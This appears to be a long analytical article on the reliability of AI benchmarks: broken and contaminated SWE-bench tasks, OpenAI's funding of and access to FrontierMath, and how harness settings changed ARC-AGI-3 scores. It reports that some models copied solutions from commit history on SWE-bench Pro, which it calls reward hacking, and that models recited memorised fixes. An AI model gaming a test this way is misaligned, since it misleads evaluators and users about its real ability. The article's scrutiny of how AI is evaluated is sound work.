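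The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose to check, which were ones that a model often failed. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, still well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated and called "relatively low" in a review. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page.

OpenAI's selection also kept it from finding tests that accept bad code, since a model passes those. The evaluator METR looked for this opposite error in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed AI-written patches that had passed the automatic grader, and would have rejected many of them. The reviews covered only 95 of the 500 tasks, but they show why a score of 80% doesn't mean a model can do 80% of a programmer's small jobs to a professional standard.

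### How the answers leaked

OpenAI's second finding was contamination. SWE-bench is especially prone to it because its tasks come from public code that developers use for training. Companies often add a canary string to benchmarks they publish, a unique piece of text that lets other developers filter the benchmark out of their training data. But Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told Latent Space that the GitHub projects from which SWE-bench's tasks are drawn contain no such string.

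In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues compared how well models did on tasks from that year and on older tasks. Most models did about equally well on both, which suggested that they weren't copying fixes from memory. GPT-4 was the exception, though the researchers had tested it on only a quarter of the tasks.

By 2026 the evidence was much stronger. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, based on a bug report for Django, the tests required a new setting called edit_only, which wasn't clearly requested in the report. The model wrote in its reasoning that a setting of that name might have been added around Django 4.1. It had apparently learned this from release notes published after the bug report.

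OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, for up to 15 turns each. Because GPT-5 had the answers, another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models questioned could reproduce details of some tasks. Gemini recited the fix for a Django bug when given only the task's ID number, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment from a deleted part of the code.

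This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. The 31 near-impossible tasks are worth 6.2 points on Verified. Models may have solved some of them by guessing how a project names things rather than remembering, and memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks.

Anthropic later reported scores of 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 93.9% for Mythos. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Mythos's score means it passed at least 51 of them. Readers on the discussion site Hacker News noticed the conflict and suggested explanations including contamination and skill at guessing names. Others said that Anthropic's report on Mythos dealt with contamination convincingly. A very high score is consistent with OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI had called the flawed tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", but it doesn't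 show how well a model writes code.

Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, replied in the same Hacker News discussion. He congratulated Anthropic and agreed that Verified was now saturated, but said that anyone scoring below 93.9% still had room to improve. He recommended his team's newer tests, including SWE-bench Multilingual, which has tasks in nine programming languages.

### SWE-bench Pro

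OpenAI recommended a different successor, SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025 with longer tasks and more protection against contamination. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects; some of the tasks may take a professional programmer days. Scale AI published 731 of the tasks and held back the rest, including a set from companies' private code. People checked each task and added details where the original description had too few. At launch, every model scored below 45%.

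Scale AI named its benchmark SWE-bench Pro without Yang's approval, but he told Latent Space that it was "a great benchmark". When OpenAI recommended Pro in February 2026, it said that its tests for contamination had found far fewer problems in it and that no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory.

It had not yet audited Pro's tests in the same way. A day after the recommendation, the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, with analysis by Claude. Many tests barely checked the feature in question. One task was to let people register on a website without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. In another, the original programmers had mistakenly made "is not one of" mean the same as "is one of", and only code that repeated the mistake could pass the tests. A commenter who had audited the whole set estimated that 15–24%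 of the tasks were unsolvable, and said that Pro's maintainers had not replied to a report.

In June 2026 Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its index of coding agents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had copied the correct solution from the project's commit history, the record of all changes to its code. This is clearly reward hacking. A tester can prevent it by deleting the later commits, as Epoch AI does for Verified.

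By then, the best score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On 8 July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. In a separate review, five engineers per task examined the same 286 and judged 249 broken. These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of the public tasks, and OpenAI's estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so neither count includes any broken tasks among them.

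Some of the faults were the same as in Verified. In one task, for example, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two. This time OpenAI also looked for tests that were too lenient, and the engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks. A model can score 80.3% on a benchmark with 30% of its tasks broken partly because some of the broken tasks are too easy to pass.

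Scale AI does not appear to have answered the audit publicly. Some developers still use its test, SWE-bench Pro. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August technical report on a model for scientific work, includes the test, but the model's developers changed the test environment so that the model couldn't find answers in the commit history.

### Expert or competitor

OpenAI may have been the organisation best placed to find these faults. It could pay for several expert reviews of each task, and it had thousands of attempts by its own models to examine. Olivia Watkins, who works on evaluations at OpenAI, told Latent Space that a bad task is much easier to spot when you can compare it with a strong model's best attempt. OpenAI's staff found the edit_only case because they could read GPT-5.2's reasoning.

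OpenAI is also a competitor, and it gained from the second withdrawal. In Artificial Analysis's index, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. When the index replaced Pro with another test, the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76, overtaking Claude Code with Opus 4.8. OpenAI published its criticism of Pro three or four weeks later, in the week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

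The February decision doesn't fit this explanation as well, because OpenAI endorsed Pro when Google's Gemini 3 was scoring higher on it than OpenAI's own models. The faults are also real, whatever OpenAI's motives were. Its February post gives the ID of each faulty task it describes, so programmers can check them. The forum audit had found serious faults in Pro months before OpenAI did, and Artificial Analysis had also dropped Pro before OpenAI.

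OpenAI's judgement about which test to use next deserves less trust. It recommended SWE-bench Pro largely because the tasks were harder and less contaminated, but an outsider needed only a day to find that many of the tests were bad. OpenAI also cited GDPval, its own benchmark, as an example of writing tasks privately and having trained reviewers grade them. Such a test may be better, but a developer would control both the questions and the grading.

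Anthropic kept reporting scores on Verified despite OpenAI's advice. Outsiders can also run a public test themselves. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran current models on Pro with the same set-up, after checking that it could reproduce the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. That check confirms that OpenAI reported those scores accurately, but the reproduced scores still come from a test with broken tasks.

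## FrontierMath: a mathematics test paid for by a developer

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, in November 2024 and keeps most of its problems unpublished to avoid the contamination that affected SWE-bench. But OpenAI paid for the work, owns the 300 core problems and can read most of the solutions, which no other developer can see. Epoch disclosed the funding only when OpenAI announced a record score on the test, and disclosed OpenAI's access about a month later.

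### How the test works

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, which cover most major branches of modern mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take several days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* explains that Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and that Tier 4 is research-level. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the first complete version, which had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch published 12 of these 350 problems as samples.

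Each FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, often a whole number or a formula, that a program can check, whereas the proofs that mathematical research usually produces need an expert to check them. The model submits a short Python function that returns the answer. One public problem, as Epoch first worded it, had the answer 281,718,171,540. A model has almost no chance of guessing a number like that, while guessing scores 25% on MMLU. But because the program checks only the answer, a model gets full credit even if it spotted a numerical pattern that it couldn't prove.

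The model can run Python code while it works, for up to 30 seconds at a time. It can read and write up to one million tokens in total, and once it has used 660,000, it must submit an answer in its next message. Until November 2025, the overall limit was 100,000 tokens. Epoch AI raised it because models were running out of tokens increasingly often.

### The contract with OpenAI

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the main terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems after Epoch had approached several possible funders. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for an earlier pilot. OpenAI owns all 300 problems and can read them, along with the solutions to all but a held-out set of 50. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems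 or answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly.

These terms are ordinary for commissioned work, since a client usually owns what it pays for, but here the client also sells the products that the test measures.

### From the announcement to the apology

Before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to name it as the funder. OpenAI didn't give permission until shortly before the launch of o3, so the announcement didn't mention its funding. When FrontierMath was announced, leading models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% of the problems.

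On 20 December OpenAI presented o3. Its chart, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, showed the new model scoring 25.2% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2.0%. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper on the benchmark but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could read the solutions.

In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role (Fortune, 2025). More than 60 mathematicians had contributed and signed agreements to keep the problems secret. According to the post, most believed that only Epoch would use their work. Some might have refused to help an AI developer, or asked for more money than they would accept from a non-profit.

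Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. But in a fuller statement soon afterwards, Epoch said that the agreement "did not prevent" it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both can be true if the contract only barred Epoch from naming the company. However, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch had told contributors about OpenAI if they explicitly asked. This doesn't fit with a ban on naming OpenAI, unless they asked after the launch of o3.

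The early accounts also conflict about the held-out set. Besiroglu described it as if it already existed and let Epoch verify models' abilities independently. Epoch's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that the team was still developing it, and Epoch AI confirmed in its statement that it was "finalizing" the set. So when OpenAI published the 25.2%, Epoch had no finished held-out set to check it with.

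Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose this information publicly. By June 2025, it had also said that OpenAI's sole access had reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models. It had committed to keeping ownership of future benchmarks and giving AI companies equal access to them, for example by publishing a test or offering to sell access to any company.

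### What OpenAI could do with the solutions

The crudest misuse would be to train a model on the solutions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to do this, and an OpenAI researcher said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders can't check either statement. They are plausible for o3, because it launched only about six weeks after the benchmark's announcement, but this argument is weaker for each later model.

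A developer can also benefit from a test without training on its problems. If it can run the test at any time, it can try many experimental versions of a model and keep the methods that raise the score. Those methods may improve the model's mathematics in general or only its performance on this kind of problem. OpenAI's rivals have only their public scores to guide them.

The held-out set protects against some of this, but not very well. OpenAI can read the 50 problems, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them, although that would be deliberate cheating. The set is also small. Suppose a model solves 40% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI can read. If access made no difference, it should solve about 40% of the held-out problems too, but the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(0.24/250 + 0.24/50), or 7.6 percentage points. Epoch could be fairly confident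 of an unfair advantage only if the held-out score were about 15 points lower. It would probably miss a smaller advantage, even one large enough to put a model at the top of a launch chart.

Testing a model can expose private problems to its developer. When a model runs only on its developer's computers, Epoch AI has to send the problems there. DeepSeek-V3.2 is an open model, so Epoch could avoid sending the problems to DeepSeek by running the model on servers at another company, Fireworks. But those servers returned so many errors that Epoch scored the model on a random sample of 100 problems instead of the usual 290.

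### Different scores for the same models

Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's tests of o3 and o3-mini, and its own results differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems, whereas Epoch got 11%, according to the forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computing power. OpenAI also used a set of 180 problems from November 2024, while Epoch used its later set of 290.

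The 180 problems probably all went into the later set. If so, the choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. A model that scores 32% on 180 problems has solved about 58. Even if those included the ten problems that Epoch later published and left out of its scores, and the model failed all the newer ones, it would still have solved about 48 of the 290, or 17%.

The rest could come from the harness and the computing power. Epoch's old token limit supports this, since a model that runs out of tokens gets no credit. But OpenAI also reported that o3-mini solved more than 28% of the Tier 3 problems, a surprisingly small drop from its score on the whole test. Epoch, using a lower reasoning setting, found that the model did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. A better harness may help most with hard problems, which would bring the tiers' scores closer together. Earlier exposure to the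 problems would too, and the published scores aren't enough to separate these explanations.

### The audit of 2026

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the findings were valid but promised a full human review before changing any scores. On 12 June it released the second version of the benchmark.

| | First version | Corrected | Removed | Second version | Private problems in second version |
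|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 285 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 41 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 326 |

Epoch had changed or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%), far more than the roughly 6.5% of MMLU questions estimated to contain errors. Scores rose on the second version but rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch posts in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old scores were therefore fairly reliable for comparing models but a poor measure of how much mathematics a model could do.

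The audit also changes how to read some of Epoch's earlier work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists an October 2025 newsletter that said models had solved 57% of FrontierMath's problems at least once and that less than 70% were within reach. Some of the unsolved problems must have been too hard, as readers would have assumed, but others probably had a wrong answer in the key.

These errors remained for 19 months partly because FrontierMath's problems were private. Hardly anyone outside Epoch and OpenAI could read them, whereas anyone could look for faults in SWE-bench Pro's public tasks.

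As with SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI supported a repair that raised its own models' scores. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 engagements with OpenAI. The rankings stayed stable, which is some reassurance that the corrections didn't favour OpenAI over its rivals.

### Scores on 41 problems

Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% in September 2026 means it solved 40 of them. If the 41 problems are a random sample of the research problems that Epoch's mathematicians might have written, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 87% to 99.9%. Tier 4 could show that Astra was far ahead of older models, but with only one problem left unsolved, it can't measure how much better the next model is.

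Technical faults matter more on a small test. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems that existed at the time. Because of time pressure, Epoch scored these attempts as they were, and they usually counted as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, a score of 2%. If it had also solved all eight affected problems, it would have scored 19%. That is very unlikely given its weak performance, but two or three more correct answers would have changed how the result looked. xAI paid for the test and provided computing credits. Epoch says that it signed no confidentiality agreement and would have published any result.

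Correcting a grading error on even a single problem can affect a comparison between models. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed its grader for one Tier 4 problem and found that the grader had rejected correct answers from five model set-ups, all OpenAI's, whose scores each rose by about 2 points after the fix.

### Do private questions give better scores?

Private questions reduce contamination, but buyers also want to know whether a high-scoring model will be useful. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a computer simulation to study this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. Six imaginary developers compete for 51 groups of users, who choose a model partly by its benchmark scores. Each developer has a level of ability in each of six areas, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities, plus noise. A group's satisfaction is also a weighted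 average of them, but the weights depend on what its members need. Developers can't see a benchmark's exact weights, so they estimate the weights from their scores and invest accordingly.

For each of 13 benchmarks, the researchers measured the gap between a developer's score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs the benchmark matched best. They compared a market where all the benchmarks were public with one where all were private. When language models made the developers' decisions, keeping the benchmarks private narrowed the gap on 10 benchmarks and widened it on three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In a simpler version with fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine.

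The gap can widen because the simulation gives private questions slightly different weights from public ones. Suppose a developer's model has an ability of 80 in reasoning and 60 in knowledge. On a public medical benchmark that depends 80% on knowledge and 20% on reasoning, it scores 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 = 64. If the private questions depend 60% on knowledge and 40% on reasoning, it scores 68. Doctors who use the model are no better off, so a score that was already too high is now 4 points further from their experience. On a benchmark that mostly tests reasoning, a similar shift toward knowledge lowers the score and usually narrows the gap.

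This result depends heavily on how Dave and colleagues represent privacy. When they gave the private questions the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. They chose the benchmarks' weights by hand and did not test whether real private questions differ from public ones in this way. They therefore present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast. They also didn't simulate a sponsor that can read the answers, so the study doesn't bear directly on OpenAI's contract.

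The hypothesis still matters for anyone who uses a held-out set as a check. If Epoch's 50 held-out problems included a larger share of geometry than the other 250, a model weak in geometry would score lower on them even if its developer had never looked at a solution. A fair check needs held-out problems of the same kind and difficulty as the rest.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch's newer mathematics tests use problems that have no known solution, so the question of who can read the solutions doesn't arise. In January 2026 it launched FrontierMath: Open Problems. In each task, the model must produce something that is hard to find but easy for a program to check, such as a graph with certain properties.

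Writing the checking programs has proved difficult. Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*. Epoch estimates that 10–40% of the problems can't be solved in the required form. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Daniel Litt, a mathematician on the project's editorial board, warns that some programs may check for less than the problem requires, or have a weakness that a model can exploit. He considers human review essential.

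In September 2026 Epoch released a second set, FrontierMath Erdős, of 68 conjectures associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their difficulty and importance. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. Epoch published all the problems and its harness, and gave each of five models one attempt per problem with a budget of $300. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

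Astra nearly scored three. Epoch didn't yet know the model's prices, so its software used an older model's prices, and each attempt that reached the limit actually cost $545–572. One of Astra's solutions had cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it once they knew the real prices. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra solved five of the problems at least once, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

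A model can be good at mathematics and still score low on this test, because it also has to write its proof in Lean. Epoch AI cites an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean code. Contamination will also return as people publish solutions. Epoch can then leave out any problem that someone solved before a model's training data cutoff, but the test will shrink each time.

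OpenAI is also involved in Open Problems, one of these newer tests. Epoch AI credits Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, with funding the pilot, and lists a 2026 engagement with OpenAI for the "Open Problems Verifier". Epoch named no sponsor when it announced FrontierMath Erdős. Its largest listed donor is the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which gave $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch gives no amounts for its contracts with companies, so outsiders can't tell how much of its income comes from OpenAI. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, which gives it a small financial interest in the industry it measures.

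Epoch AI now states on its FrontierMath pages that OpenAI funded the benchmark, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. But its new rules on ownership and equal access apply only to later benchmarks. Epoch reports that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the second version of FrontierMath.

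## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two test setups, two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation is a non-profit that François Chollet, an AI researcher, and Mike Knoop founded in April 2024. It runs its benchmarks itself and gives no developer, including those that fund it, special access to the hidden tasks, so it avoids the main problem with FrontierMath. But its scores depend on the harness. On 3 September 2026, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, with one harness and 99.9% with another.

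### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model works out a pattern from a few examples and returns a grid that follows it. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of turn-based games instead. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying the controls and watching what changes, then plan how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. People see the screen and press buttons, while a model gets each screen as text and replies with an action.

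The foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It therefore measures how much experience a player needs to learn the game by counting the actions the player takes to finish a level. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives a level's score as (h/a)², where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the model took. No level can score more than 1, and later levels have more weight.

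Suppose a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and human baselines of 10, 20 and 30 actions:

- On level 1 the model takes 8 actions. (10/8)² is 1.56, which the cap reduces to 1.
- On level 2 it takes 40 actions and scores (20/40)², or 0.25.
- It never finishes level 3 and scores 0.

Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0)/6, or 25%, even though it finished two of the three levels and beat the human baseline on one of them. Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error more heavily, so a model that needs ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% instead of 10%. But reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time without losing points.

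ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the human baseline as the median number of actions among the players who finished each level. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. At the launch in March, however, The Decoder described the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players, which is harder to match than a median. On a level where the second-best player took 10 actions and the median player 15, a model that took 20 would score 25% against the March baseline and 56% against the median. If ARC Prize changed the baseline used for scoring, its later scores are somewhat more generous than its early ones.

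ARC Prize also reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that each game was solved by some testers, not that a typical tester solved them all.

### Safeguards and sponsors

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* divides the tasks into three sets. Anyone can play the public games. The foundation tests developers' models on a semi-private set and keeps a third set, which very few people can access, for its prize competition. The second set is only semi-private because its tasks pass through the developer's servers during a test, so the foundation requires every developer to sign a zero-data-retention agreement, a promise not to store the tasks. It admits that some may still leak, which is partly why it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

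Other rules limit the influence of developers and foundation insiders. Board members and staff who have a financial interest in a developer, or have worked for it, must disclose this and take no part in decisions about its models. The foundation publishes a result within 30 days of a model's release, or of finishing the test if the model is already public, and no sponsor can delay publication. A developer may display the "ARC Prize Verified" badge only next to a score the foundation has verified. If someone manipulates a result, the foundation can remove it and ban them from future tests.

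An academic panel oversees the process by reviewing the policy and the general method, but it doesn't review each result. When ARC Prize announced the panel in November 2025, it named four professors and expected more to join. A year later, its policy listed three. Outsiders can still watch replays of how a model played.

The same announcement reported donations from five AI laboratories, the foundation's first from such companies. The money was for more games, the software that runs them and outreach to researchers. ARC Prize states that donations don't affect its testing and that sponsors never see the hidden tasks. However, an earlier version of its home page invited people to donate to gain "visibility, access, and influence in the world's top AI research community", and listed xAI and Google among its featured community. The offer didn't include access to the tasks, but it is still awkward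 for an organisation that ranks its donors' products.

### The expensive preview of o3

The foundation's scores had already raised questions about cost two years earlier. A preview version of OpenAI's o3, presented in December 2024, scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1 at $200 per task and 88% at more than $1,000 per task, according to the forum comment *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). ARC Prize's policy now caps a run at $10,000, which would have paid for 50 tasks at the lower price and fewer than ten at the higher one.

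A score for a preview doesn't necessarily apply to the model that customers later get. ARC Prize published a separate analysis of o3 in April 2025. According to the same forum comment, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had also scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1 by November of that year, at about 49 cents per task, roughly a four-hundredth of the preview's cost.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's missing memory

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The foundation gave every model the same prompt and a minimal harness with no tools, to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of people who build a harness for the test. An experiment with Duke University supported this choice. With a handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't.

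Scores remained close to zero in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May, reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and examined 160 replays to explain the low scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8% on the semi-private set. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record 30.16% for Anthropic's model. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 at only one reasoning setting.

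Sol's score surprised OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI staff read some of Sol's attempts and published their findings on 29 July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). They blamed two features of the official harness.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see a list of its moves with brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. For example, if Sol discovered on its twelfth move that a switch opens a gate but didn't write this down, it would have to work it out again from the list of moves. Once the twelfth move was deleted, Sol could only rediscover this by playing, which would use up actions and lower the score.

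OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. One keeps the reasoning from earlier turns. The other, called compaction, summarises old material when the conversation gets too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

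The diagnosis is convincing, but the 38.3% is a self-reported score on public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared it with Opus 5's 30.2%, which ARC Prize had obtained on different games with a different harness. Sol's score on the semi-private games with the new settings is also hard to estimate. ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects models to do better on the semi-private ones, but with the official harness Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones.

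Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. He would allow general settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. He said that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he thought this acceptable if the foundation clearly reported the settings and the cost.

### Two scores for Astra

Five weeks later, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context, which for Astra were the two that OpenAI had recommended in July.

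| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

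The harness mattered far more than the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning turned off, Astra should have had little reasoning to keep from one move to the next, so most of the jump from 35.2% to 96.7% probably came from better handling of the game's history. ARC Prize, like OpenAI, changed both features together, so its results can't confirm this.

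On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning effort, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. Surprisingly, runs with a lot of reasoning usually cost less than runs with little. ARC Prize doesn't give a reason, but a model that plans well may finish in fewer turns, and every extra turn means processing the game's history again.

The foundation runs each setting only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The adapter scores average 98.3%, and the well-known 99.9% is the highest of the six. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6%, the score at maximum effort. A developer can thus choose which of several valid results to publish, though the choice hardly matters here because both figures are so close to 100%.

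### The $10,000 limit

ARC Prize's policy limits the cost of a run on the semi-private set to $10,000, and all twelve of these Astra runs exceeded it. The cheapest cost $17,332, and together they cost about $358,500. A few days after the launch, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still carried a note that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000 to run. The foundation has since revised the policy, which now describes both harnesses but still includes the limit and has no explanation for the Astra runs.

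Free credits may explain this. ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices but accepts free use of models from developers, so it may have paid much less than the listed amounts. But the policy makes no exception for free credits, and the foundation doesn't say who paid for these runs.

Enforcing the limit would have greatly changed the results, since the leaderboard counts unfinished tasks as wrong. If every game had cost about the same, the 62.7% run would have stopped after 38% of the games and scored about 24%, and the best adapter run would have scored about 53%. If the limit cut short any earlier model's run, comparing that model with Astra is unfair.

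People are still much cheaper than Astra. The foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 25 of them public. Even if the other 110 were all in the semi-private set, Astra's cheapest run would have cost about $158 per game.

### A shared harness or the developer's own

The Standard harness makes scores comparable and lets outsiders see more of what the model is doing. Astra's notes on one game include "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records where it was and what it was carrying. The adapter, by contrast, carries forward reasoning that not even ARC Prize can read. The foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep.

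OpenAI argues that its customers don't use its models this way. It trains the models to reason before acting and to keep that reasoning, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests a setup that OpenAI doesn't sell. The comparison with humans strengthens this argument, because ARC Prize tries to give people and models the same testing procedure, but the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

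A shared harness may also suit some models better than others. According to The Decoder, one point in dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, part of Opus 5's lead over Sol came from the difference in interfaces.

The adapter score is the better guide for a buyer who wants a model for long tasks and will use the same settings. The Standard score is better for ranking models, but it partly measures how well a model takes notes. With a better memory, Astra solved nearly all of the games missing from its 62.7% score, so that score doesn't mean it was unable to work them out.

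Chollet's line between general settings and custom harnesses is harder to apply to other companies' products. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run of Opus 5 on 25 games. The harness let the model search a log of everything that had happened and write its own programs, and the model wrote 734. The company says its customers use the same harness, but for this run it had added code to store each game board in a file and to read the model's moves in the benchmark's format. The company also promotes the idea that harnesses matter, and ARC Prize did not verify its score.

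In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) let models learn from each other. GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games and wrote manuals, and a smaller Google model that used the manuals scored 96.42%. A player with a manual doesn't have to discover the rules, and discovering them is most of what ARC-AGI-3 was designed to measure. ARC Prize keeps such results apart from its verified scores. On its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, developers report their own scores on the public games, and ARC Prize checks them only in exceptional cases.

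### How 99.9% met 7.8%

In its launch announcement, OpenAI gave Astra's score as 99.9% and described the benchmark as saturated. Many news reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%. TNW later admitted that its launch coverage had made this comparison without mentioning that the two scores came from different harnesses.

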